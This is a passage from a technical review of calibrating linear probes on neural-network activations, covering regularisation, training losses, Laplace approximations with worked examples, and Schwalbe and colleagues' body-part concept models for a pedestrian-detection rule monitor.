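Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression (a linear probe trained with BCE) is overconfident even when its form is exactly right and it has many more examples than weights. If we treat each fitted logit as the true logit plus an estimation error, the largest fitted logits are large partly because of the error. If the error has a quarter of the variance of the true logits and both follow bell curves around zero, a fitted logit of 2 corresponds to a true logit of 1.6 on average. The probe then gives a score of 0.88, but at most 83% of such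 cases are positive.

Bai and colleagues also show that whether a classifier is overconfident depends on the shape of the function that turns logits into scores. They construct another function, with a matching loss, that makes the classifier underconfident at some scores.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, extended this theory to a setting close to probing. They studied penalised logistic regression on the features of a network layer with fixed random weights, using artificial Gaussian inputs so that the true probabilities are known. They found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Even with the best penalty, as they added features, the calibration error followed a curve similar to "double descent", in which an error falls, rises and falls again. A Bayesian method that averages over many settings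 of the weights was well calibrated in this model but made more mistakes.

These results explain mechanisms in idealised models. They can't predict the ECE of a particular probe, whose features come from a trained network and whose true logit may not be linear.

### Regularisation, early stopping and probe size

The usual way to keep the weights from growing too large is to add a penalty to the average BCE, most often λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. With any λ above zero, the loss is minimised at finite weights, even if the classes are separable. A very small λ leaves the probe overconfident, while too large a λ shrinks the logits so much that the probe becomes underconfident. If λ is huge and the offset is unpenalised, the weights are close to zero and the probe predicts roughly the base rate for every case. Choosing λ by the lowest ECE could select this probe even though it doesn't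 distinguish the classes, so the log loss on held-out data is a better guide.

Accuracy is also a poor guide for choosing the penalty, because it depends on which side of the threshold a score lies and so hardly changes with the scale of the logits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks for satellite and other geographic data, chooses the penalty that gives its linear probes the highest accuracy. The stated aim is for any miscalibration to reflect the network and the probe rather than the choice of penalty. But a penalty chosen this way still sets the scale of the logits, so it remains a possible cause of miscalibration.

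The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the activations. If all activations are ten times as large, the probe needs weights only a tenth as large to produce the same logits, so the penalty on them is a hundred times smaller. Rescaling each activation to a standard deviation of 1 before training makes values of λ comparable between layers and networks.

Early stopping limits the size of the weights without a penalty. Training usually starts with weights near zero, where all scores are nearly equal, and the logits grow with each step. Stopping when the validation loss begins to rise prevents further growth. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) analyses the case in which the training examples are separable but the population isn't, and shows that gradient descent produces a calibrated model if stopped early but not if run to the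 end.

Jordahn and Olmos (2024), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, tested a related procedure on image classifiers. They trained a large network, froze its feature layers, and then trained a new classifier on top with the same images, using cross-entropy and early stopping. ECE fell from 5.9% to 2.2% on CIFAR-10, from 21.7% to 7.1% on CIFAR-100, and from 3.5% to 0.4% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

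The new classifiers had three layers, so they weren't linear probes, and the figures are for the best of several layer widths. Jordahn and Olmos doubt that the improvement comes only from less overfitting, because the loss on the training images also fell. Still, their result suggests that a classifier trained on frozen features needn't be as overconfident as the network that produced those features.

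The size of the probe matters too, since every additional weight makes it easier to separate the training cases. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared four kinds of probe that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The experiment used five open models with 600 training and 400 test examples in each of three subjects. In related experiments, Kale reduced the activations to 128 numbers before fitting the probes. For probes that read the activations after the model had answered, the average ECE with ten equal-width bins was:

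| Probe | Factual questions | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| Ridge regression | 0.222 | 0.263 | 0.332 |
| Network with one layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| Network with two layers | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

Ridge regression is a linear probe with a squared-error loss and a penalty on the weights. The order was similar for probes applied to activations from before the answer, with logistic regression best in all three subjects. Kale attributes the multilayer probes' poor results to overfitting, and the size of their errors fits this explanation. A probe would get an ECE of 0.48 if its scores were all close to 0 or 1 and it was wrong on nearly half the cases.

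Logistic regression did best in this comparison, but its scores were still far from calibrated. Its ECE was two to four times the noise floor, which is about 0.05 for 400 evenly spread scores in ten bins. Kale used the default penalty settings. Increasing the number of training examples from 25 to 500 lowered the average ECE of the probes on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, from 0.230 to 0.144.

Kale also sampled the examples so that neither correct nor incorrect answers exceeded 65%. The reported errors therefore apply to that mix. On questions that a model nearly always answers correctly, the same scores would probably be too low.

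### Comparing losses for probes

BCE and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, so with unlimited data and a suitable probe, training on either gives the same probabilities. With a few thousand examples the results can differ, and the evidence on which loss is better is mixed.

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on language models that act as judges, using the Brier score as the loss. Each judge reads two answers to a question, reasons about them and picks the better one. The probe uses the judge's activations at the last token to predict whether the verdict is correct. Radharapu and colleagues trained each probe on 4,000 verdicts, half about objective correctness and half about human preferences, and tested it on the remaining 10,000 or so verdicts and on two other datasets.

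On new verdicts about correctness, the probes' ECE ranged from 0.018 to 0.075 across six judges, compared with 0.074 to 0.213 for the judges' stated confidence. On RewardBench, a dataset the probes had not seen in training, stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.007 to 0.078 compared with 0.067 to 0.190 for the probes.

Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes' cautious scores, which they consider an advantage where false positives are harmful. The offset rule also holds for the Brier score, so there may be a simpler explanation. A probe's average score matches the share of correct verdicts in its training data. The judges were right on about 63% of the preference verdicts but 86% of those in RewardBench, so the probes' scores will be too low on RewardBench unless the activations reflect that its questions are easier.

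They then compared losses on three of the judges. The table gives the ECE with Brier training first and BCE training second:

| Test data | LLaMA 70B | Qwen 32B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 0.037 / 0.164 | 0.103 / 0.211 | 0.157 / 0.187 |
| Correctness | 0.037 / 0.150 | 0.081 / 0.128 | 0.133 / 0.129 |
| JudgeBench (new data) | 0.062 / 0.218 | 0.084 / 0.153 | 0.146 / 0.162 |
| RewardBench (new data) | 0.120 / 0.065 | 0.148 / 0.080 | 0.191 / 0.096 |

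Brier training was better in eight of the nine comparisons outside RewardBench, and BCE was better in all three on RewardBench. Since RewardBench has the highest share of correct verdicts, a probe whose scores are generally too high would do well on it and badly elsewhere. BCE's advantage there may therefore come from overconfidence.

The comparison doesn't settle which loss is better, because how the probes' outputs were converted to scores may have mattered as much. Radharapu and colleagues describe using the raw output of the linear layer, clipped to between 0 and 1, as the score. This suits a probe trained with squared error, which learns to predict the label directly. A probe trained with BCE normally needs a sigmoid. Without one, a logit of 0 would give a score of 0 instead of 0.5, and a logit of 1 would give a score of 1 instead of 0.73. If they scored the BCE probes this way too,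 part of those probes' calibration error comes from the missing sigmoid.

Focal loss modifies BCE to give less weight to cases the probe already predicts well. Its results varied greatly with the settings. On preference verdicts with LLaMA 70B, changing one setting from 10 to 20 lowered the ECE from 0.252 to 0.063. Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, so a low ECE at one setting gives little reason to expect a low ECE on other data.

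Kale found that the squared-error probe was worse calibrated than the BCE probe in every subject, while Radharapu and colleagues found the opposite on most of their data. The two studies differ in the penalty, the number of examples and how they treat the outputs, and any of these could affect calibration more than the choice between two proper losses.

A broader benchmark from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, also found no universal winner. *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features* compares training losses for linear probes in 15 combinations of image dataset and frozen network. The best choice depended on the type of network:

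- With CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the improvements came from adding a direct penalty on the gap between confidence and accuracy. Not every setting showed an improvement.
- With DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, no loss reliably achieved much more than temperature scaling, a correction that divides all logits by one number after training.
- With convolutional networks trained on the same kind of images as the probe, the best losses gave cases different weights according to the confidence of the prediction or its margin over the alternatives.

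Someone training a new probe therefore can't choose a loss from a published ranking. Penalised BCE is a reasonable starting point because its optimum is known and a linear probe can reach it reliably. An alternative should replace it only if it achieves a lower held-out log loss, with the penalty tuned separately for each training loss. Without separate tuning, the comparison may only show which loss suits the default penalty.

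## Applying a Laplace approximation to a probe

Training with penalised BCE gives a probe a single list of weights, although many other lists would fit the training data almost as well. These alternatives give similar scores on inputs that resemble the training data but can disagree widely on unusual ones, and a score from the single list doesn't show this disagreement. A Laplace approximation estimates how far the weights could plausibly vary and averages the scores over that range. It can be applied without retraining, using only the finished probe and its training data.

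### From one list of weights to many

In Bayesian statistics, one starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before seeing any labels. The labels turn it into a posterior, which describes which weights are plausible afterwards. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, explain how ordinary training fits into this view. A penalty on the squared weights corresponds to a prior in the shape of a bell curve around zero. The total loss is

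L(w) = sum of the log losses of all cases + (τ/2) × sum of the squared weights

Here τ is the prior precision, which is one divided by the prior variance. The posterior is proportional to e^(−L(w)), so the weights with the lowest loss are the most probable, which is why they are called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

The loss here is a sum over cases, so if someone trained the probe on the average BCE with a penalty coefficient of λ/2, the matching prior precision τ is λ times the number of cases. For example, with 20 cases and λ = 0.05, τ is 1.

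At the MAP estimate w* the slope of the loss is zero, so close to it the loss depends only on its curvature H:

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

Inserting this quadratic approximation of the loss into e^(−L(w)) gives a Gaussian centred on w*, with the inverse of H as its covariance. The more steeply the loss rises around w*, the fewer other weights fit the data and the smaller the variance.

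For BCE, the slope of a case's loss with respect to its logit is s − y, so the curvature is s(1 − s), which does not depend on the label. A case with a score of 0.5 contributes 0.25, but one with a score of 0.99 contributes only 0.0099. Confident cases therefore provide little information about the exact size of the weights. If the classes are separable and the penalty is weak, nearly all training scores are close to 0 or 1, and the prior determines most of the variance.

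A Laplace approximation needs fewer additional approximations for a linear probe than for a deep network. A deep network's loss can have many minima, and the Laplace approximation covers only the region around one of them, whereas penalised BCE for a linear probe has a single minimum. A deep network's outputs also aren't linear in its weights. Daxberger and colleagues note that the calculation for a linear last layer needs no linearisation.

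### The steps

1. Train the probe with penalised BCE until the loss stops falling. To include the offset b, add a constant activation of 1 to every x and treat b as its weight.
2. Run the training cases through the probe and compute H = τI + Σ s(1 − s) x xᵀ. The matrix x xᵀ contains the products of all pairs of activations, and I is the identity matrix. If training didn't penalise the offset, its entry in the prior term is 0.
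3. Invert H to get the covariance S of the weights.
4. For a new x, compute the mean of the logit, m = w*·x, and its variance, v = xᵀSx.
5. Output sigmoid(m / sqrt(1 + πv/8)).

The prior term has a plus sign because a penalty increases the curvature of the loss. One equation in *Laplace Redux* misprints it as a minus sign, which could produce a negative variance when there are few training cases. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) derives the plus sign, and *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) also uses it in its formula for fine-tuned language models.

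The last step is an approximation because the average of a sigmoid over a bell curve has no exact formula. Statisticians replace the sigmoid with the cumulative distribution of a bell curve, which has almost the same shape and whose average they can compute exactly. They call this the probit approximation because probit regression uses the same function.

### An example with one weight

Suppose a probe has a single activation x, no offset, and a prior variance of 1 on its weight w. The training set has ten cases at x = 1, nine of them positive, and ten at x = −1, one of them positive. The loss is lowest where 18 − 20s = w, with s = sigmoid(w). This gives a weight of 1.54 and a score of 0.823 at x = 1.

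All 20 cases contribute the same curvature, so H = 1 + 20 × 0.823 × 0.177 = 3.91, and the variance of the weight is 0.256. At x = 1 the logit has the same variance, and step 5 divides it by 1.05. At x = 5 the variance is 25 times as large, and the divisor is 1.87. Without rounding the intermediate values, the scores are:

| Activation | Original score | Score after Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.823 | 0.812 |
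| x = 5 | 0.9995 | 0.984 |
| x without limit | approaches 1 | approaches 0.992 |

The effect is much greater at x = 5, where there were no training cases. Weights within two standard deviations of 1.54 range from 0.53 to 2.55. At x = 5, these weights give scores from 0.93 to almost exactly 1, so the original score of 0.9995 is far more confident than the data justify.

At x = 1, however, the Laplace correction makes the score less accurate if the observed frequency of 0.9 is close to the true one. The penalty had already lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.823, and the correction lowers it further. Matching a frequency of 0.9 requires a weight of 2.2, and a weight at least that far from zero has only a 3% chance under a prior with variance 1.

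Even under this prior, 0.812 is slightly low. Averaging over the exact posterior by numerical integration gives 0.820, because the exact posterior is skewed towards larger weights and a symmetric bell curve cannot capture this skew.

### What the formula can and cannot correct

Step 5 divides the logit by a number that is at least 1, so it moves every score towards 0.5 or leaves it unchanged. This is the right direction when a probe is overconfident because it was trained on too little data. Bai and colleagues found overconfidence in logistic regression that comes from estimation error, and the Laplace variance estimates the size of that error for each input.

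If the scores are already too close to 0.5, Laplace makes them worse. It also can't correct a shifted offset. In the earlier example of class-balanced BCE, a pixel with a 2% chance of showing an arm scored 0.5. Laplace leaves that score unchanged whatever the variance, because its logit is 0. The pixel with a 0.1% chance scored 0.047, which was already far too high, and Laplace raises it further.

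The Laplace approximation can worsen calibration for rare concepts, even if the probe was trained with ordinary BCE. Nearly all the scores for a rare concept are below 0.5, so Laplace raises nearly all of them. The average score, which BCE had matched to the base rate, is then normally too high. With a logit variance of 1, for example, a score of 0.001 becomes 0.0029. This increase hardly affects the ECE, but it matters when a logical rule joins thousands of background pixels with OR.

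The correction doesn't change any prediction at a threshold of 0.5, because it divides the logit by a positive number, which keeps the logit's sign. Kristiadi and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, since the correction can't reduce accuracy. At any other threshold, predictions can change. In the example, an alarm that rings above 0.99 would ring for x = 5 with the original score but not with the corrected one.

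The order of the cases can change too, because each has its own variance:

| | Logit | Logit variance | Original score | Score after Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.877 |
| Case B | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.924 | 0.810 |

The AUROC may therefore rise or fall. It rises if the high-variance cases are the ones the probe tends to get wrong.

The correction fades as the training set grows. Suppose the example had ten times as many cases with the same frequencies:

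| | 20 training cases | 200 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the weight | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Score at x = 1 | 0.823 → 0.812 | 0.890 → 0.888 |
| Score at x = 5 | 0.9995 → 0.984 | 0.99997 → 0.9998 |
| Limit for large x | 0.992 | 0.9999997 |

This makes sense for estimation error, which shrinks with more data, but other causes of miscalibration don't. If 5% of the labels in each class were wrong, for example, the corrected score at x = 5 would still be almost 1, when it should be at most 0.95.

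Exact Bayesian averaging guarantees calibration on average if the true logit is linear in the activations and the prior matches the way true weights arise. Suppose a simulation draws the true weights from the prior, draws labels with the probabilities that these weights imply, and computes the exact Bayesian scores. Over many such runs, 80% of the cases scored 0.8 would be positive, because the score is the probability of a positive given the training data. A real probe can still be miscalibrated when both conditions hold, because it has only one concept and one training set, and the bell curve only approximates the exact posterior.

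### Confidence far from the training data

The limit of 0.992 in the example is a case of a general theorem. Kristiadi and colleagues start from an earlier result about ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers almost always makes such a network's confidence in some class approach 1. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature doesn't prevent this, because the logits still grow without limit.

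A bell curve over the weights of the last layer is enough to prevent it. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence then approaches a value no higher than

sigmoid(‖w*‖ / sqrt(πκ/8))

where ‖w*‖ is the length of the weight vector and κ is the smallest eigenvalue of S, which is the smallest variance that the weights have in any direction. The reason is that the logit grows in proportion to the input, but so does its standard deviation. Their ratio settles down, and so does the score.

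The theorem has several conditions:

- The classifier has two classes and a linear last layer on top of a fixed ReLU network.
- The covariance gives every direction a positive variance.
- The score comes from the probit formula.
- The bound applies in the limit, as the input grows. Only if the ReLU network has no offsets does the theorem also rule out higher confidence at finite scales, beyond a certain point.

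Most probes on language models don't meet these conditions, because transformers aren't ReLU networks of this kind and text inputs can't be scaled up. But the inequalities in the proof also apply directly to activations. If x includes the constant 1 and S covers the offset, the bound holds for every activation vector, whatever network produced it.

The bound may be too high to be useful. In the example with 200 training cases, the limit was 0.9999997. The theorem also doesn't cover calibration on ordinary inputs, or on unfamiliar inputs whose activations have a normal size. The exact average over the bell curve has a different limit, the probability that the weight is positive. In the example with 20 cases, this is about 0.999, compared with 0.992 from the probit formula.

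### Choosing the covariance

A full covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of weights. For a probe on 4,096 activations, that is about 16.8 million entries, or 67 megabytes at four bytes each. This is manageable for a single probe, but inconvenient for a separate probe on every layer of a large model. A concept model with 256 channels and an offset needs only 66,049 entries, so there is no reason to simplify its matrix.

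If a probe has more weights than training cases, an algebraic rule called the Woodbury identity gives exactly the same variances from a smaller matrix, with one row and one column per training case. For Marks and Tegmark's 354 statements, this matrix has about 125,000 entries instead of 26 million, but the method also requires keeping the training activations.

The simplification that takes the least compute keeps only the diagonal of H and treats all weights as independent. *Uncertainty-driven Embedding Convolution* (2025) does this for logistic classifiers on text embeddings, fitted with 50 labelled examples in each of two languages. Daxberger and colleagues advise against the diagonal approximation because it performed significantly worse in their comparison.

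A probe with two activations shows why. Suppose the two were always equal in training, and that H has 10 in both diagonal entries and 9 in the other two:

| New activations | Logit variance, full covariance | Logit variance, diagonal only |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in training | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| (1, −1), never seen in training | 2.00 | 0.20 |

The diagonal version gives both inputs the same variance, which overstates the uncertainty for the familiar input and understates it tenfold for the unfamiliar one. Activations in trained networks are often correlated, so this error is likely to matter for probes.

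Kronecker factoring is a compromise for layers with many outputs. It splits the curvature into one matrix for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs, which take far less space than a matrix for all pairs of weights. Daxberger and colleagues recommend it as a good balance of quality and speed. For a probe with a single logit, though, the full covariance is the better choice. The output matrix is then a single number and the input matrix is as large as the full covariance, so factoring saves no space. It also replaces the sum of s(1 − s) x xᵀ with a product of separate averages, which loses the information about which cases the probe was confident about.

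### Choosing the prior precision

The obvious prior, the one that matches the training penalty, may describe plausible weights poorly, because people usually set that penalty for accuracy or leave it at a default. Daxberger and colleagues recommend tuning the prior and give two main ways to do it.

The first needs no extra labels. It picks the τ with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all weights that the prior allows. For D weights, the Laplace approximation of its logarithm is

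−(total BCE) − (τ/2) ‖w*‖² + (D/2) log τ − ½ log det H

The first two terms reward weights that fit the data and that the prior considers plausible. The other two penalise a prior that spreads its probability over far more weights than the data support. In the one-weight example, retraining the probe for each value gives:

| Prior precision τ | Log marginal likelihood | Score at x = 1, before and after |
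|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.83 | 0.823 → 0.812 |
| 0.2 | −8.16 | 0.880 → 0.863 |
| 0.01 | −9.13 | 0.899 → 0.879 |

The value is highest at a precision of about 0.2, which brings the corrected score much closer to the observed 0.9. Most of this improvement comes from the weaker penalty during training, not from the Laplace step.

One can also keep the trained weights and change τ only in H. The value of τ then affects only how far the scores move towards 0.5. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence never rises as the prior variance grows, and that the scores approach their original values as the variance approaches zero. With the weight fixed at 1.54, the score at x = 5 is 0.997 for a precision of 10 and can't fall below 0.975, however weak the prior.

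The second way is to try several prior variances and keep the one with the highest log-likelihood on validation data. This tests the scores on new cases, but it requires labels that can't be used again for the final test. Kristiadi and colleagues object that validation cases usually resemble the training data, so they give little evidence of how uncertain the scores should be on other inputs. They add a second set of unusual inputs (they used images of random noise) and reward uncertain predictions on it. The result depends on which unusual inputs one picks. Raising the prior variance too far to make predictions on these inputs uncertain also makes predictions on ordinary inputs underconfident.

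A badly chosen prior precision τ can ruin a large probe's scores. Suppose a probe is trained on 354 statements and reads 5,120 activations, each with a standard deviation of 1. The statements can inform at most 354 directions, so the weights keep their full prior variance in at least 4,766 directions. If the activations were uncorrelated and τ were 1, a new statement's logit would have a variance of about 4,800. Step 5 would then divide the logit by 43, which would turn a score of 0.99995 into 0.56. With τ = 1,000, the same logit would still give 0.997. Correlations between real activations would reduce the effect, but the prior determines much of the variance whenever a probe has more weights than training statements.

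### Formula or sampling

An alternative to the probit formula is to draw weights at random from the bell curve, compute a score with each and average the scores. Daxberger and colleagues found that the formula gave the best results on a last layer for the computation it required, although sampling was sometimes better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) prefers sampling, citing earlier work in which samples from the full covariance gave the most accurate and best calibrated predictions.

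The disagreement matters little for a yes/no probe, because only one logit is uncertain and the user can integrate over it numerically. This takes a few lines of code and avoids both the error of the probit formula and the noise of sampling. Daxberger and colleagues describe 10 or 20 samples as standard practice for large networks. In the example, the scores at x = 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.07 across the plausible weights, so an average of 20 samples is typically off by 0.016, which is more than the correction of 0.011.

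### Defaults of the laplace library

Daxberger and colleagues published Laplace, a software library for PyTorch. According to its documentation, the library by default treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain and uses a Kronecker-factored covariance. Torch Uncertainty's *LaplaceApprox*, a wrapper around the library, has the same defaults and also uses the probit formula. The last-layer default covers all of a linear probe trained on saved activations, but it ignores the uncertainty in the earlier layers of a probe with several layers.

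According to its class reference, the Laplace library sets the prior precision to 1 by default. *Laplace Redux* describes tuning by marginal likelihood as part of the recommended default, but in the software this requires a separate call, without which the value stays at 1. The reference is also inconsistent about the default for the last step. The function's signature selects the probit formula, while the parameter's description lists sampling, so setting the option explicitly is safer. The project page warns users not to expect the library "to work automatically" and tells them to experiment with the settings.

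The library expects one output per class, so to use a probe with one logit, one can rewrite it as two outputs whose difference is the old logit. But the library's version of the probit formula for several classes uses the variance of each output separately and ignores their correlation. Part of that variance is common to both outputs and cancels in the difference, so it shouldn't affect the score. In the one-weight example, with a prior precision of 2 on each output's weight to match the original probe, this formula gives 0.978 at x = 5 instead of 0.984. Programming the five steps directly avoids the problem. For concept models that score pixels, the library also requires the class dimension to come last, which isn't the usual order for image networks in PyTorch.

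### When the variance is wrong

The sum in H assumes that training cases are independent, as Daxberger and colleagues state at the start of their derivation. Pixels are far from independent, because enlargement creates near-copies of each position, 256 in the earlier example of a 25 by 25 grid, and the sum counts them all. If every case in the one-weight example appeared 256 times, the variance of the weight would fall from 0.256 to 0.002, and the correction would almost disappear even though no information had been added.

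Fitting the concept model on the original grid removes the copies made by enlargement, but neighbouring positions in one photograph remain related. To correct for this, one can divide the sum in H by an estimate of how many cases together give as much information as one independent case. For the statements with 20 paraphrases per fact, the earlier formula from survey statistics gave 10.5. Setting the "temperature" of the likelihood above 1 in the library applies this kind of division. The resulting variance is still rough, because a single number can't describe how the errors within an image are related.

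The variance can also be wrong because the weights aren't a MAP estimate. With early stopping, the loss still has a slope at the final weights, so they aren't the centre of the posterior. Dice loss isn't a sum of log losses, so e^(−L(w)) doesn't describe the probability of the weights given the labels. The software may not reveal either problem. *laplax* (2025), which presents a similar library, points out that a suitable penalty guarantees a valid covariance at any weights, not just at the minimum. One can therefore compute a Laplace correction for a probe trained with Dice loss, but the width of the bell curve then comes from a different loss than its centre.

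The variance covers only uncertainty about the probe's own weights. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) describes last-layer Laplace as keeping all earlier layers fixed, which for a probe means the entire network below it. The calculation therefore treats the activations as certain, even if the network has represented the input wrongly. If the network produces the same activations for a puppet's arm as for a human arm, the probe gives both the same logit and the same variance. Averaging over the probe's weights then can't lower its confidence for the puppet alone.

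## What Laplace approximations changed in experiments

In theory, a Laplace approximation should matter most for a model with many weights and little data, and hardly at all when the data determine the weights precisely. Experiments from 2021 to 2023 covered both situations. In the experiment on concept models, Laplace greatly lowered the calibration error of models trained with Dice loss or class-balanced BCE. It made almost no difference to models trained with ordinary BCE, which were already better calibrated.

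### Laplace on body-part models

Schwalbe and colleagues ran this experiment in 2022 with automated driving in mind. A pedestrian behind a parked car may show only an arm or a leg, and a detector that misses the person is dangerous. Schwalbe's doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), includes the experiment and argues that developers need to be able to verify rules about such parts before they can call a system safe.

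The two detectors were Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, which is about a third of the size. For each detector, the team trained the five body-part models on COCO images. In the training masks, an eye, wrist or ankle was a filled circle around its keypoint, and an arm or leg was a set of circles joined by lines. The width of the circles and lines was 5% of the person's estimated height. Training ran for at most seven passes through the images, with early stopping and no penalty on the weights. The team then applied the Laplace approximation with a full covariance matrix.

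The table shows the averages over the five concepts for Mask R-CNN, before and after the Laplace approximation. Overlap is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true masks divided by the number in at least one of them, counted over all test images.

| Training loss | ECE | MCE | Overlap at threshold 0.5 | Overlap at best threshold | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCE | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.146 → 0.140 | 0.218 → 0.218 | 0.297 → 0.297 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
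| Dice loss | 0.010 → 0.001 | 0.621 → 0.451 | 0.263 → 0.263 | 0.265 → 0.264 | 0.59 → 0.52 |
| Class-balanced BCE | 0.083 → 0.022 | 0.879 → 0.772 | 0.047 → 0.056 | 0.115 → 0.228 | 0.95 → 0.91 |

With Laplace, the Dice models reached the same rounded ECE as the BCE models, but their MCE was still three times as high.

The results favour training with BCE over training with another loss and then applying a Laplace approximation. Even without Laplace, the BCE models had a lower MCE than the other models had with it. They also produced the best masks when the threshold was tuned on validation images, though the Dice models did better at a threshold of 0.5. Schwalbe and colleagues chose BCE for their rule monitor.

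The MCE of the BCE models fell from 0.146 to 0.140, which is weak evidence of a benefit. The MCE varied between the five concepts with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the table gives no results from repeated training runs. Schwalbe and colleagues didn't try temperature scaling or any other simple correction on their concept models. They cite earlier work in which approximate Bayesian methods usually did better, but that work didn't use concept models.

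### Why BCE left little to gain

A concept model with a few hundred weights can hardly memorise thousands of images, so its estimation error, which the Laplace approximation addresses, should be small.

The formula for the covariance S makes this more precise. For a training case with score s and logit variance v, the product s(1 − s)·v measures how much the uncertain weights matter. Over the whole training set,

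Σ s(1 − s)·v ≤ number of weights

This holds because the matrix H contains the same terms s(1 − s) x xᵀ, and S is the inverse of H. Without a prior, the two sides would be equal, and the prior only lowers the left side.

Suppose a concept model with 257 weights is trained on 10,000 images. Even counting only the 625 positions of a 25 by 25 grid, and not the enlarged pixels, there are 6.25 million cases. If s(1 − s) averages 0.01, as it might for a rare concept, its sum is 62,500. The average logit variance, weighted by s(1 − s) so that uncertain cases count most, is then at most 257/62,500, or 0.004. The Laplace approximation would divide a typical logit by 1.0008 and change a score of 0.9 to 0.8998.

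If only one position in a hundred carried independent information, the limit would be 0.4, and the score of 0.9 would fall to 0.88. But the standard formula would leave out most of this uncertainty.

The BCE models' remaining MCE of about 0.14 probably has other causes, which averaging over plausible weights does not correct. The true logit may not be a weighted sum of the activations, or the worst bin may contain so few independent pixels that its gap is partly chance.

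### Averaging or a second fit?

The larger gains with the other two losses may not come from averaging. In their appendix, Schwalbe and colleagues list a "second stage training of the Laplace approximation parameters" that uses BCE as its loss, but they don't explain which parameters this stage fits. If it changed a concept model's weights or offset, part of the gain would come from retraining with a better loss. The published averages provide some evidence about this, but it isn't conclusive.

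For class-balanced BCE, averaging alone doesn't seem to explain the drop in binary ECE from 0.083 to 0.022. An overlap of 0.047 at a threshold of 0.5 means that only about one in 20 of the pixels scored above 0.5 belongs to the concept, assuming that the model finds most of the concept's pixels. Averaging can lower these scores, but not below 0.5. Even if they all fell from 1 to 0.5, the gap between score and frequency would shrink only from 0.95 to 0.45. Scores below 0.5 are also too high after class-balanced training, and averaging raises them further. Averaging could therefore lower the ECE to about 0.04 at best.

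This argument fails if the reported ECE is the top-label version, as the paper's definition of calibration suggests, because opposite errors can then cancel.

The overlap of the masks is a second clue, and it doesn't depend on the version of the ECE. Averaging leaves every score on its side of 0.5, so the overlap at that threshold should stay the same. It did for BCE and Dice loss, but it rose from 0.047 to 0.056 for class-balanced BCE. Enlarging the grid mixes neighbouring scores, which could move the edges of the masks a little, but a shift in the weights or the offset would be a simpler explanation.

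The rise in overlap at the best threshold, from 0.115 to 0.228, is less informative, although it looks more impressive. Before Laplace, the best threshold was 0.95 for all five concepts, which suggests that 0.95 was the highest value the search tried. Class-balanced training inflates the scores so much that the true optimum may be well above 0.95. If Laplace only lowered the highest scores, it would bring the optimum within the search range, and the overlap would improve even though the pixels were still ranked in the same order.

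The Dice models' overlap at 0.5, by contrast, stayed at 0.263, so the second stage probably did not change their weights. A complete refit with BCE should have brought the overlap close to the 0.218 of the BCE models and the MCE close to 0.14. Averaging is a plausible explanation here because Dice loss produces extreme scores, which leave the weights more uncertain.

But the second stage may still have determined how far the averaging moved the scores towards 0.5. The appendix refers to a 1992 paper by David MacKay on setting the prior precision from the training data. If Schwalbe and colleagues fitted the prior precision with BCE, the size of that shift depended on the labels. Laplace would then resemble temperature scaling, except that each pixel also has its own variance. Fitting a single temperature to the same Dice models would show how much the per-pixel variances add.

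### The effect on the rule monitor

The rule monitor looks for body parts where the detector finds no person. To test it, Schwalbe and colleagues counted an image as faulty if missed person pixels filled at least half of some 33-by-33-pixel window. They then compared the monitor's alarms with the faulty images, using the BCE-trained concept models with and without the Laplace approximation.

The usual summary of such a comparison is the F1 score. It combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of faulty images that trigger an alarm) by taking their harmonic mean. In the Boolean version of the monitor, a program rounds all scores to yes or no before evaluating the rule. The arrows again show the change from Laplace:

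| Detector | Logic | AUROC | F1 at threshold 0.5 | F1 at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet D1 | Boolean | 0.671 → 0.676 | 0.421 → 0.411 | 0.749 → 0.749 |
| EfficientDet D1 | Łukasiewicz | 0.690 → 0.695 | 0.557 → 0.592 | 0.752 → 0.755 |
| EfficientDet D1 | Product | 0.689 → 0.696 | 0.500 → 0.523 | 0.751 → 0.753 |
| Mask R-CNN | Boolean | 0.619 → 0.620 | 0.146 → 0.144 | 0.455 → 0.458 |
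| Mask R-CNN | Łukasiewicz | 0.632 → 0.632 | 0.282 → 0.295 | 0.462 → 0.461 |
| Mask R-CNN | Product | 0.632 → 0.632 | 0.244 → 0.243 | 0.466 → 0.465 |

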